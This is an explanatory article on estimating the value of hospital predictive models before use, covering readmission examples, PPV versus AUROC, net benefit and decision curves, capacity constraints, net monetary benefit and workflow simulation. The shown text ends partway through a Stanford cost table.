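# Estimating the financial and clinical value of a hospital predictive model before it is used

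## What does a hospital have to estimate before it turns on a predictive model?

A hospital predictive model is software that estimates each patient's probability of some event, such as sepsis, a missed appointment or death within a year. Hospitals use these probabilities to decide who receives a service they cannot give everyone. A model costs money and takes staff time, and a bad one can harm patients, so a hospital normally wants to estimate what the model will achieve before anyone acts on its output. It has to base that estimate on past patients' records and on assumptions about what staff will do and how much it will help.

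A common case is readmission, a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. About 13% of discharged patients in the United States are readmitted, according to national figures that *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites. In a hypothetical hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year, a nurse telephones patients after discharge to check their medicines and book follow-up visits. The nurse has time for four calls on each of 250 working days, or 1,000 calls a year. Each morning a model ranks the newly discharged patients by predicted risk, and the nurse works down the list until time runs out.

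The nurse is invented, but *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) uses the records of a Los Angeles hospital to simulate a very similar case. Each working day, one clinician sees the eight surgical patients with the highest predicted risk.

### The basic terms

A patient's risk score is the probability that the model gives them, and the threshold is the score at or above which the hospital flags a patient for action. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be based on medical reasons. For a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. The nurse's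 threshold, by contrast, is the score of the last patient there is time to call, so it changes from day to day.

Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 patients return within 30 days, and the 1,000 flagged patients include 300 of those who return. Every patient falls into one of four groups.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 true positives | 700 false positives | 1,000 |
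| Not flagged | 1,200 false negatives | 7,800 true negatives | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of events the model catches, here 300 of 1,500, or 20%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who would have had the event, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. Sensitivity is low partly because the hospital can make only 1,000 calls, which would limit even a perfect model to 67%.

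AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration measures how closely the predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with scores near 20% will return.

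### Why a high AUROC does not show how much good a model does

Developers rely heavily on AUROC. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026), a review of models for lung complications around surgery, found that most studies still reported it as their main measure. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of ranking, but add that there is no threshold above which a model counts as useful.

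Part of the reason is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91. A woman almost certain to have cancer would then score below 1%, and a hospital with a 10% threshold would flag nobody. This fault would not affect the nurse working down a ranked list, because the order would stay the same. But a hospital that flags every patient above a fixed score could miss patients without noticing.

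AUROC also summarises the whole list, while the nurse sees only the top of it. Alkayali and colleagues built a readmission model from 617,841 discharges at 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals. It had an AUROC of 0.796 and good calibration, with an average predicted risk of 16.5% and an actual rate of 16.3%. The PPV was 74% when the model flagged the top 5% of patients, 57% at 10% and 43% at 20%. With the same AUROC, then, about a quarter of calls or more than half could go to patients who would not have been readmitted, depending on how far down the list staff go.

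The timing of the action also affects the PPV. If the Mayo hospitals had wanted to prevent only second-week readmissions, the PPV among the top 5% would have dropped to 16%, because few patients return in any one later week.

Positive predictive value (PPV) also generally falls when an event is rarer. Suppose a model catches 60% of events and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 15% of 10,000 patients have the event, the model flags 900 of them correctly and 850 other patients wrongly, for a PPV of 51%. If only 2% have the event, it flags 120 correctly and 980 wrongly, and the PPV drops to 11%, even though the model ranks patients equally well in both cases.

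The Los Angeles simulation shows that a model's value also depends on when its score is available. Mišić and colleagues used 19,331 surgical admissions, 969 of which led to a readmission through the emergency department, to simulate a service in which a clinician works only on Mondays. Using LACE, a published readmission score, the clinician saw 91 patients who later returned. Using a regression model without laboratory results, the clinician saw 155, although that model's AUROC was slightly lower (0.728 against 0.737). LACE needs the length of the hospital stay, so staff can calculate it only on the day of discharge, and a patient who goes home on a Tuesday never appears on a Monday list. The regression model produces a score as soon as surgery ends. When the simulated clinician worked all five weekdays, the gap shrank to 456 patients with LACE and 502 with the regression model.

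AUROC is still relevant. Adding laboratory results to the regression model raised its AUROC to 0.854 and the Monday count to 258. But a hospital could not have worked out 91, 155 or 258 from the AUROCs alone.

### From predictions to events averted

Whatever form an estimate takes, it nearly always comes down to one multiplication:

**events averted = patients scored × share flagged × PPV × share acted on × assumed effect**

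The share acted on is the portion of flagged patients who actually receive the service, since some do not answer the telephone and on some days the nurse is ill. The assumed effect is the share of bad outcomes that the action is supposed to prevent. If the nurse reaches 60% of the flagged patients and a call prevents 15% of the readmissions that would otherwise happen, the sum is:

10,000 × 10% × 30% × 60% × 15% = 27

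In words, the model flags 1,000 patients, 300 of them are heading for a readmission, the nurse reaches 180 of those, and 27 stay at home because of the call. Turning this into a value takes one more line:

**net value = events averted × worth of each event averted − costs**

Readmissions in the Los Angeles simulation cost about $14,500 each, so averting 27 of them is worth roughly $390,000. If the nurse costs $120,000 a year and the software $100,000, about $170,000 remains.

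Suppose each of the five estimates is 25% too high. The hospital actually scores 8,000 patients and flags 8% of them, the PPV is 24%, the nurse reaches 48%, and a call prevents 12% of readmissions. The original estimates would have seemed reasonable during planning, but together the errors inflate the result by a factor of 3.05 (1.25⁵). The program prevents about 9 readmissions instead of 27, and the $170,000 gain becomes a loss of about $90,000.

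Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but there is reason to expect most of them to be optimistic, since the people who choose the figures are often the people who want the project. Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues (2021) warn decision makers about this optimism in *Is risk stratification likely to improve the use of NHS resources?* Some of the factors also depend on each other. If a hospital doubles the share of patients it flags, the PPV will fall. In the Mayo data, flagging four times as many patients (20% instead of 5%) finds only 2.3 times as many future readmissions.

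A hospital can count the patients it scores, choose the share it flags, and estimate the PPV from past records. Kaiser Permanente's readmission programme in 21 Californian hospitals, for example, assigned follow-up to 19.5% of 411,507 discharged patients (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*). The assumed effect of the intervention is much less certain. Mišić and colleagues used 10% for a service that nobody had yet tried on patients, and noted that an earlier meta-analysis had found an average reduction of 18%. Alkayali and colleagues used 20% and called the result illustrative. Wyatt and colleagues' worked example implies less than 6%. In the nurse's case, that range alone changes the estimate from 10 averted readmissions to 36.

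The multiplication also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone flagged. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, caution that ranking patients by risk does not identify those who will benefit from a particular intervention. For example, the sickest patients may be readmitted regardless of what the nurse says.

Published figures for "number needed to treat" are not always comparable, because papers count different patients. Wyatt and colleagues use 18, counting only patients who would otherwise have gone into hospital. Alkayali and colleagues count every flagged patient, dividing 1 by the product of the PPV and the assumed effect, and get 6.7 for the top 5%. Calculated this way, the 18 becomes 50. The two interventions therefore differ more than sevenfold, although the published figures differ less than threefold.

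It is often more informative to work backwards and calculate what the project would have to achieve to break even. Wyatt and colleagues do this for a general practice with 5,000 patients. A model flags the 2% at highest risk, or 100 patients, with a PPV of 36%, so 36 of them are expected to be admitted. If the intervention prevents one in 18 of those admissions, it averts two. At £2,000 an admission, the practice can spend at most £40 on each flagged patient and still break even. A manager can then judge whether any service at that price could prevent that many admissions.

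The same method works for the other factors. In the Monday-only simulation, the model with laboratory results covered the clinician's cost once the assumed effect passed roughly 2%, while LACE needed nearly 6%. The nurse's programme needs a little over 8%. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) gives an example for the PPV, using a model at Stanford's hospital that picks out inpatients likely to die within a year so that staff can discuss their wishes for care. A conversation with the right patient saved about $8,400 and one with the wrong patient cost about $3,300, so the hospital would break even if about one in three of the patients picked out were the right ones.

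### Compared with what, and for whom?

The 27 averted readmissions are relative to calling nobody, the comparison that makes the model look best. If the nurse called 1,000 patients chosen at random, 15% of them would otherwise be readmitted, and equally effective calls would avert 13 or 14 of those readmissions. About half the benefit therefore comes from having a nurse make the calls, whether or not the model picks the patients.

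Comparing the model with present practice is an even harder test. A nurse who chooses patients by experience, with a PPV of 20%, averts 18 readmissions a year without any software. The model then averts nine more, worth about $130,000, and costs $100,000. Hoessly (2026) argues in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that where a hospital already uses an established model, that model is the relevant benchmark.

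Hospitals are most likely to forget to compare a model with acting on every patient. Hoessly shows that a model does better than acting on everyone only when the patients it places below the threshold have an actual event rate below the threshold, provided that the threshold reflects the actual harms and benefits of acting. Net benefit, the usual measure for this comparison, subtracts false positives, weighted by their harm, from true positives. In *Predicting scheduled hospital attendance with artificial intelligence*, a telephone reminder for an MRI scan costs £6, a missed scan costs £150, and a call prevents about a third of missed scans. A call therefore pays for itself when the patient has more than about a 12% chance of not turning up. If even the patients with the lowest scores are above 12%, the hospital should call everyone and does not need the model.

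The nurse's hospital is in this position. Ten nurses could call all 10,000 patients for $1.2 million and avert 135 readmissions worth almost $2 million, a far better result than the $170,000 from one nurse and a model. The model is worth using only if the hospital cannot hire the other nine nurses, or does not trust the 15% effect enough to spend $1.2 million on it. At an effect of 5%, calling everyone would lose about $550,000.

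All these calculations count $14,500 as a saving, but who saves it depends on whose gains the estimate includes. The patient avoids a hospital stay. An insurer that pays for each stay saves the price of the readmission, while the hospital pays the nurse and may lose the income from the readmission. An estimate for the same model can therefore be positive for the insurer and negative for the hospital. An estimate for society as a whole would add effects that neither of them accounts for, such as days off work. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford's health system reviews proposed models. The ethical part of that review considers benefits and harms to patients, clinical staff, the health system, relatives and insurers, and the financial part measures the change from the current situation. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted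 risk stratification of indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (2026) takes the payer's perspective and compares a clinician using AI with a clinician alone over the patient's lifetime.

### The usual order of tests

Hospitals generally test a model in order of rising cost and risk. They first run it on the records of past patients to measure PPV, sensitivity and calibration, preferably using their own patients and a later period than the training data covers. They then simulate the workflow by passing the same patients through the proposed service with its staffing limits. Mişić and colleagues describe this simulation as a stepping stone between building a model and using it live. In the next stage, silent deployment, the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores, which can reveal faults in the live data. The last stage is a pilot or a trial, in which staff act on the scores.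 Diao, Wedlund and Kvedar (2021), in *Beyond performance metrics*, an editorial on the Los Angeles work, judge simulation useful for first answers but no substitute for a randomized trial. Only the last stage can measure the effect of acting on the scores, which hospitals have to assume in the earlier stages. Marafino told Kaiser Permanente Division of Research that hospitals rarely test whether their prediction systems change outcomes. In such a trial of Prism, a risk tool for British general practices, in 32 practices with 230,000 patients, unplanned admissions, emergency attendances and total costs all went up.

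## How are right and wrong predictions combined into one measure of benefit?

The nurse's list of 1,000 patients included 300 who would have returned to hospital and 700 who would not. The value of the list depends on the cost of a wasted call relative to the benefit of a useful one. A hospital can express that comparison as a threshold and use it to weigh false positives against true positives.

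### Where the threshold comes from

In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the rule for a doctor deciding on treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a later commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, defines the two quantities their model needs, harm and benefit, as differences in utility, the value given to an outcome in money, years of life or any other unit. Harm is the utility a patient without the disease loses by being treated, and benefit is the utility a patient with the disease gains.

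The same reasoning works for a phone call. If a patient has probability p of the event, acting brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p. Acting is worthwhile when p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm, which rearranges to:

**p > harm / (harm + benefit)**

The right-hand side is the threshold, usually written pt. The 12% threshold for reminding patients about MRI scans comes from this rule. The harm is the £6 spent on a needless call. When the patient would have missed the scan, a call saves £50 on average, so the benefit is £44 after subtracting the £6 cost of the call. Dividing 6 by 6 + 44 gives 0.12.

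For the readmission nurse, the threshold depends heavily on the share of readmissions a call is assumed to prevent. At the original 15%, a $120 call to a patient who would otherwise be readmitted saves $1,305 on average (60% × 15% × $14,500), so the threshold is 120 / 1,305, or 9.2%. At 5%, the threshold rises to 27.6%.

Harm can be measured in health instead of money. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug to prevent heart attacks that causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of those who take it. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%.

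A threshold also implies how bad a missed event is relative to an unnecessary action. At the 10% threshold used for the ovarian tumours, the ratio of harm to benefit is 1 to 9, so missing one event is as bad as nine unnecessary actions. Doctors can choose that ratio without assigning a utility to any outcome.

### Net benefit

For a whole group of patients, take acting on nobody as the starting point. Every true positive then adds one benefit and every false positive subtracts one harm, so the total gain is TP × benefit − FP × harm, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin proposed dividing this total by the number of patients, n, and by the benefit. After the second division the result counts true positives, and all that remains of the utilities is the ratio of harm to benefit. The threshold rule fixes that ratio at pt / (1 − pt), which gives:

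**net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt / (1 − pt)**

*Tailored Bayes*, a paper on building risk models when some errors are worse than others, works through the same algebra with all four utilities written out and reduces them to a single number that a doctor can plausibly supply.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will have the event. At a threshold of 10% it flags 100 patients, 30 of them true positives and 70 false positives. Each false positive counts for 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, of a true positive:

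0.030 − 0.070 × 1/9 = 0.022

This net benefit is equivalent to finding 22 of the patients who will have an event, with no false positives. Acting on all 1,000 patients would catch all 50 events but produce 950 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.050 − 0.950 × 1/9 = −0.056. That is worse than acting on no one, which always has a net benefit of zero. A perfect model would have a net benefit of 0.050, the event rate.

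Vickers and colleagues recommend counting unnecessary actions avoided when current practice is to act on everyone, as when urologists routinely take a biopsy from every man with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. In the example, the gap in net benefit between the model and acting on everyone is 0.078. Multiplying this by nine gives 0.7, which is equivalent to avoiding 700 unnecessary actions per 1,000 patients without missing any event. The model actually avoids 880 unnecessary actions but misses 20 events, and the calculation deducts nine avoided actions for each miss.

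If the benefit has a price, net benefit can be converted back into money. At the nurse's threshold of 9.2%, the net benefit over 10,000 patients is 300 − 700 × 120/1,185, or 229 true positives. Each is worth $1,185 ($1,305 less the $120 cost of the call), for a total of about $271,500. Multiplying the factors, as in the previous section, gives the same amount, about $390,000 of averted readmissions less the nurse's $120,000.

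That figure leaves out the $100,000 for software because net benefit counts only what depends on which patients the model flags. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction for models that need burdensome tests. Assuming the test were perfect, a doctor decides the most patients it would be worth testing to find one true case, then subtracts 1 divided by that number from the net benefit. If the answer is 200 patients, the example model's net benefit drops from 0.022 to 0.017.

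### Reading a decision curve

The example uses a 10% threshold, but other people might prefer 2% or 20%. A decision curve plots net benefit across the range of thresholds that people might reasonably choose. It has one line for the model, one for acting on everybody, and a flat line at zero for acting on nobody. The table gives four points on such a curve for the same 1,000 patients, with net benefit in true positives per 1,000.

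| Threshold | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 47 | 453 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 220 | 40 | 180 | 30.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 22.2 | −55.6 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 15.0 | −187.5 |

Net benefit is used to compare strategies at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 2%, false positives count for so little that acting on everybody has nearly the same net benefit as using the model. The net benefit of acting on everybody always crosses zero where the threshold equals the event rate, here 5%. Above that point, the main alternative to the model is doing nothing. The model's net benefit also falls as the threshold rises, because each false positive counts for more, not because the model gets worse.

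Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical prostate study in which 10% of men with raised PSA have high-grade cancer and the model's AUROC is 0.79. The model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where a very worried patient would do better to go straight to biopsy. The plot stops at a threshold of 20% because Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. At a 10% threshold, using the model is equivalent to doing about 40 fewer unnecessary biopsies per 100 men.

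A frequent mistake, according to the same paper, is to choose the threshold from the part of the curve where the model looks best. The threshold has to be chosen based on the harms and benefits before the curve can show whether the model helps.

Poor calibration lowers the curve because the threshold applies to the predicted probability. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model that did worse than taking a biopsy from every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line for the net benefit that the same ranking of patients would achieve with perfect calibration. If the two lines are far apart, correcting the probabilities may be enough, without building a new model. In their simulated data, this correction would have helped substantially at thresholds from 10% to 60%.

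*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* reports a typical result for a model that predicts an inflammatory reaction to aortic aneurysm repair. At a 20% threshold, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients, and 5.9 when the researchers tested it on a later period. Acting on every patient scored −4.0, which implies that about 17 in 100 patients had the reaction. A perfect model would therefore score about 17, so 6.7 is about 40% of the maximum. Many models still lack results like these. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that few studies included decision curves, and that those that did showed a modest gain over the established risk score.

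### Decision curves and cost curves

Computer scientists have a plot similar to the decision curve, called the cost curve, which shows expected loss instead of gain. Millard and colleagues compare decision curves with the most similar type of cost curve, the Brier curve. Both have the threshold on the horizontal axis and assume that the probabilities are well calibrated, but they weight errors differently.

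A decision curve gives a missed event a weight of 1 at every threshold t and a false positive a weight of t / (1 − t). A Brier curve gives a missed event a weight of 2(1 − t) and a false positive a weight of 2t, so the two weights always add up to 2. At a 10% threshold, the weights are 1 and 0.11 on a decision curve and 1.8 and 0.2 on a Brier curve, so both curves weight a missed event nine times as heavily as a false positive.

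The example model misses 20 events and has 70 false positives, so its Brier loss at 10% is 1.8 × 0.020 + 0.2 × 0.070 = 0.05. Acting on everybody loses 0.2 × 0.950 = 0.19. Millard and colleagues prove that:

**net benefit = event rate − Brier loss / (2 × (1 − t))**

Putting 0.05 and 0.19 into the formula gives back 0.022 and −0.056. Because the formula is linear at any given threshold, the two methods always choose the same model at that threshold.

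Net benefit and Brier loss can disagree about which of two models is better when results are added up across thresholds. For example, if model A's net benefit is higher than model B's by 4 true positives per 1,000 patients at a threshold of 5%, and B's is higher by 4.5 at 20%, then B has the higher total net benefit. Converting to Brier loss multiplies each gap by 2(1 − t), where t is the threshold. The gaps become 7.6 and 7.2, so A is better on Brier loss.

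Millard and colleagues consider neither way of weighting errors right by default. For example, if two osteoporosis drugs call for different thresholds, the decision curve's constant weight for a missed event is correct only when the stronger drug's extra effect exactly balances its extra cost. They advise working out the weights from the clinical situation. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adds that any averaging should cover only the relevant thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The widely used Brier score, which is the area under the whole Brier curve, includes thresholds that no doctor would consider. A hospital choosing between two models for one job at one threshold can ignore these questions of weighting and averaging.

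### When staff cannot see everyone flagged

So far the calculations assume that staff act on every flagged patient. If they have time for only 40 of the 100 in the example, and take them in whatever order the alerts arrive, they will see about 12 true positives and 28 false positives. Net benefit falls from 0.022 to 0.012 − 0.028 × 1/9 = 0.009. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call this the realized net benefit. When the flagged patients who get seen are effectively a random draw, it follows from the definition that:

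**realized net benefit = net benefit × capacity / number flagged**

If the staff take the 40 patients with the highest scores instead of taking patients in random order, they see 20 true positives and 20 false positives, and the realized net benefit roughly doubles to 0.018. A nurse who starts the morning with a complete list can do this, but an intensive care unit (ICU) often cannot, because it has to decide about each patient before knowing who will need a bed tomorrow.

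Singh and colleagues use a hypothetical model for ICU admission to distinguish two kinds of capacity constraint. An absolute constraint, such as having only three free beds, cannot be lifted. A relative constraint can be, for example by converting surgical beds into ICU beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the net benefit lost to the constraint, but false positives then carry a higher penalty.

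Suppose a model with a 20% threshold flags 12 of 100 patients, of whom 8 will deteriorate and 4 will not. With enough beds, the net benefit is 8 − 4 × 0.25 = 7 per 100 patients. With only three beds, filled in order of arrival, the unit admits on average two patients who need a bed and one who does not, and the net benefit drops to 1.75. The hospital then decides to convert surgical beds, but only for patients whose risk is above 50%, since each conversion may mean a cancelled operation. At that threshold, one false positive cancels out one true positive. If six of the nine remaining patients qualify and five of them will deteriorate, the extra beds add 5 − 1 = 4, for a total of 5.75. In general, each relaxation of the constraint adds the extra true positives minus the extra false positives, with the false positives weighted at the higher threshold.

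Hospitals can do this calculation before going live. Singh and colleagues suggest using it to avoid projects that a shortage would severely limit, or to look for ways around the shortage. They also found that including the constraint changes the best way to allocate ICU beds. However, the formula ignores delays. In the simulation by Mišić and colleagues, the Monday clinician received the readmission score too late, and a measure that counts only places and patients would not show this problem. Accounting for delays requires a workflow simulation.

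### Putting health and money in one sum

True positives are an awkward unit for a hospital choosing between a readmission model and a model for pressure injuries (bedsores), because the two events are not equally bad. Health economists convert both into quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people value at 0.6 counts as 0.6. *Foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis for health and medical practices* set out this kind of adjustment to life expectancy in 1977. Willingness to pay is the most that a payer will spend to gain one QALY. With that figure, health and cost fit into one formula, which *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed-days* applies to hospital beds:

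**net monetary benefit = QALYs gained × willingness to pay − extra cost**

A service that gains 0.1 QALYs per patient and costs $6,000 has a net benefit of $4,000 per patient if a QALY is valued at $100,000, and a net loss of $1,000 if it is valued at $50,000. The right value is disputed. Neumann, Cohen and Weinstein (2014), in *Updating cost-effectiveness*, argue that the customary American figure of $50,000 is arbitrary and outdated. They recommend calculating with $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, or with either $100,000 or $150,000 if an analysis can use only one value.

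Parsons, Blythe and colleagues (2023) present *predictNMB*, an R package that uses net monetary benefit to estimate how accurate a model must be to be worth using. Researchers can run it before building a model, much as they calculate how many patients a trial needs before starting it. The user enters the event rate, the QALYs lost to each event, and the cost and effect of the treatment. The package then simulates well-calibrated models with different AUROCs and compares each with treating everybody and treating nobody.

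The documentation for rOpenSci's *predictNMB* package works through an example in which an event loses a patient about one QALY and affects 5% of patients. Treatment costs about $800 and prevents about 18% of events, and willingness to pay is $28,033 per QALY. Treating a patient who would have had the event is therefore worth about $5,100 before the cost of treatment, so the threshold for treating is a risk of 800 / 5,100, or about 16%. Treating everybody loses about $545 per patient compared with treating nobody. In this example, a model with an AUROC of 0.9 does better than either treating everybody or treating nobody.

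That example uses the Youden cutoff, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity and ignores costs. The next table shows how much the choice of cutoff matters, measured as net monetary benefit per patient scored, compared with treating nobody. It uses the documentation's inputs and assumes that the scores of patients with and without the event follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Youden cutoff | 16% threshold |
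|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −$132 | $5 |
| 0.80 | −$54 | $32 |
| 0.90 | $37 | $84 |

With the Youden cutoff, a model needs an AUROC of about 0.86 to be better than using no model. With a cutoff based on the costs, even an AUROC of 0.70 yields a gain of $5 a patient, but that is only $50,000 over 10,000 patients, which would not cover software costing $100,000. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on the cutoff and the fixed costs. Most of the gain is also the dollar value assigned to QALYs, which is not money the hospital can spend.

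Parsons and colleagues took their inputs for pressure injuries from published studies. At an event rate of 5%, a model was worth having when its AUROC was above 0.8. At higher event rates, giving everybody the preventive treatment was better, so they advise developers to look for low-risk populations.

The package assumes that staff follow every recommendation and have the resources to do so. The benefit can be much lower when that assumption doesn't hold. *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations* modelled obstacles one at a time for a precision-medicine service, in which laboratory tests are used to decide who gets a treatment. A shortage of pathology staff reduced net monetary benefit by £808,746, and lack of awareness among the bodies that commission care reduced it by £4.9 million. A constraint on where the testing takes place reduced it by only £7,773.

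### What if nobody knows the utilities?

All of these measures need a ratio of harm to benefit, which critics say nobody knows. *Decision curve analysis revisited* concedes that the ratio is typically subjective and varies among doctors and patients. Gouvernet and colleagues add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find utilities hard to measure, and that doctors are reluctant to let costs influence treatment. A hospital that flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10% applies the same ratio to a parent of young children who wants every precaution and a 90-year-old who wants as little treatment as possible.

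Part of the objection applies to any use of a model, however a hospital evaluates it. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% cannot guide a decision if nobody can tell whether that is high or low. A hospital that flags patients above 20% has in effect decided that a missed event is as bad as four unnecessary actions, whether or not anyone discussed it. The nurse's list is an exception because its cutoff depends on when the working day ends, not on how anyone weighs missed events against unnecessary actions.

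With a range of thresholds, people don't have to agree on a single one, as long as the same choice is best across the whole range. In the decision curve example, someone who would accept 49 unnecessary actions to catch one event (a 2% threshold) and someone who would accept only four (20%) should both choose the model. If the lines had crossed inside the range, Vickers and colleagues would advise calling the model's benefit unproven or limiting the model to people with particular preferences. The range itself is also a judgement, and a developer who picks a narrow one makes it easier for the model to come out best.

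*The continuous net benefit* weights each threshold by its importance in the population. In its cardiovascular examples, the result was close to that from a single threshold, and even to that from a deliberately wrong weighting, which is reassuring for anyone using a single threshold. According to the paper, this may not hold when the range of thresholds is wider or the models differ more. Choosing the weights also requires knowing how preferences vary across patients, which most hospitals don't know.

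Sensitivity analysis means recalculating with different values to see which assumptions change the decision. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, this is why Pauker and Kassirer thought their model could be used without exact values. The threshold is 27.6% if the nurse's calls prevent 5% of readmissions and 9.2% if they prevent 15%. Patients with a 35% risk are worth calling in both cases, and patients with a 5% risk in neither. For patients with a 15% risk, the average in the nurse's hospital, the decision depends on the disputed share of readmissions that calls prevent, which recalculating can't determine.

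The applicability area approaches the problem from the other side, by fixing the harm-to-benefit ratio and varying the event rate. It builds on Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, who showed that a test is useful only between two probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, doctors should not treat, and above the upper one they should treat without testing. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, treat a predictive model as such a test. If TPR is the model's sensitivity and FPR the share of patients without the event that it wrongly flags, and running the model is no burden to patients, the limits are:

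**lower limit = FPR × harm / (FPR × harm + TPR × benefit)**

**upper limit = (1 − FPR) × harm / ((1 − FPR) × harm + (1 − TPR) × benefit)**

At its 10% threshold, the example model has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.074. If a false positive does one ninth as much harm as a true positive does good, the model is useful where the event rate is between about 1.3% and 20%. A hospital with a 25% event rate would do better to act on every patient. Liu and colleagues repeat this calculation for every possible threshold and add up the widths of the useful ranges to get one number between 0 and 1.

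This area often ranks models differently from AUROC. On a diabetes dataset, the model with the largest area, 0.286, ranked 23rd by AUROC. On a cervical cancer dataset, the model with the highest AUROC, 0.964, had an area of 0.010. Using this area can help a hospital whose event rate differs from the original study's or varies between wards.

The method does little for a hospital that is unsure of its utilities because it fixes the ratio of benefit to harm, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. On the diabetes data, the area for a logistic regression was 0.252 when benefit and harm were equal, 0.025 when the benefit was five times the harm, and zero at ten times, while its AUROC stayed at 0.835. The area also counts in full any event rate at which the model is even slightly better than the alternatives, including rates that no hospital will see. A hospital usually knows its event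 rate from its own records but argues about the ratio, so a decision curve is usually more useful.

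## How is a model's use simulated on past patients?

Net benefit treats a hospital's patients as one batch. In practice patients arrive day by day, and staff cannot carry spare time from a quiet day over to a busy one. Suppose a model flags three patients a day on average and a nurse can see three a day. If it flags six on Monday and none on Tuesday, the nurse sees only half of them. Some patients also refuse the service, go home before anyone reaches them, or give up waiting for a specialist.

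A workflow simulation replays past patients one day at a time to estimate how much of a model's benefit would survive these obstacles.

### The procedure

1. Assemble a historical cohort. For each patient the simulation needs the model's score, whether the patient really had the event or needed the service, and anything else the workflow depends on, such as the length of the hospital stay.
2. Draw a day. Pick a number of patients from the range the hospital really sees, then pick that many records at random. The same record can come up again on other days.
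3. Flag every patient whose score is at or above the threshold.
4. Apply the limits. Cap the number of patients staff can see, and take out those who refuse or leave too early.
5. Give each patient a utility, depending on whether they needed the service and whether they got it.
6. Repeat for thousands of days and average the utility per patient. Do this at every possible threshold and keep the best result.
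7. Work out the same average for three baselines: acting on nobody, acting on everybody, and using the model with no limits at all, known as the best case.

The hospital's simulated outcome is usually given as a percentage, where 0% is the result of acting on nobody and 100% is the best case.

### Planning conversations at Stanford

In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) followed these steps for the Stanford model mentioned earlier, which identifies inpatients likely to die within a year. The model is meant to support advance care planning, in which staff ask seriously ill patients what care they want and record the answers in case the patients later cannot speak for themselves. The researchers trained it on 97,683 admissions from 2010 to 2017, and the patient died within a year in 17.6% of them.

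Hospital records do not show which patients ought to have had the conversation. So over two months in 2019, an experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of newly admitted patients, without seeing the model's scores, and answered whether it would be a surprise if the patient died in the next twelve months. "No" meant that the patient was appropriate for the conversation. The researchers could match 178 of the 191 charts to hospital records, and the nurse had answered "no" for 29.2% of those. The model's AUROC against the nurse's answers was 0.86. In this simulation, a true positive is a patient whom the model flags and this one nurse judged appropriate for the conversation, whether or not the patient died.

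The utilities are health care costs, so lower is better.

| Outcome | Cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Appropriate, has the conversation (true positive) | $28,613 |
| Appropriate, does not have it (false negative) | $37,085 |
| Not appropriate, has it anyway (false positive) | $14,970 |
| Not appropriate, does not have it (true negative) | $11,646 |

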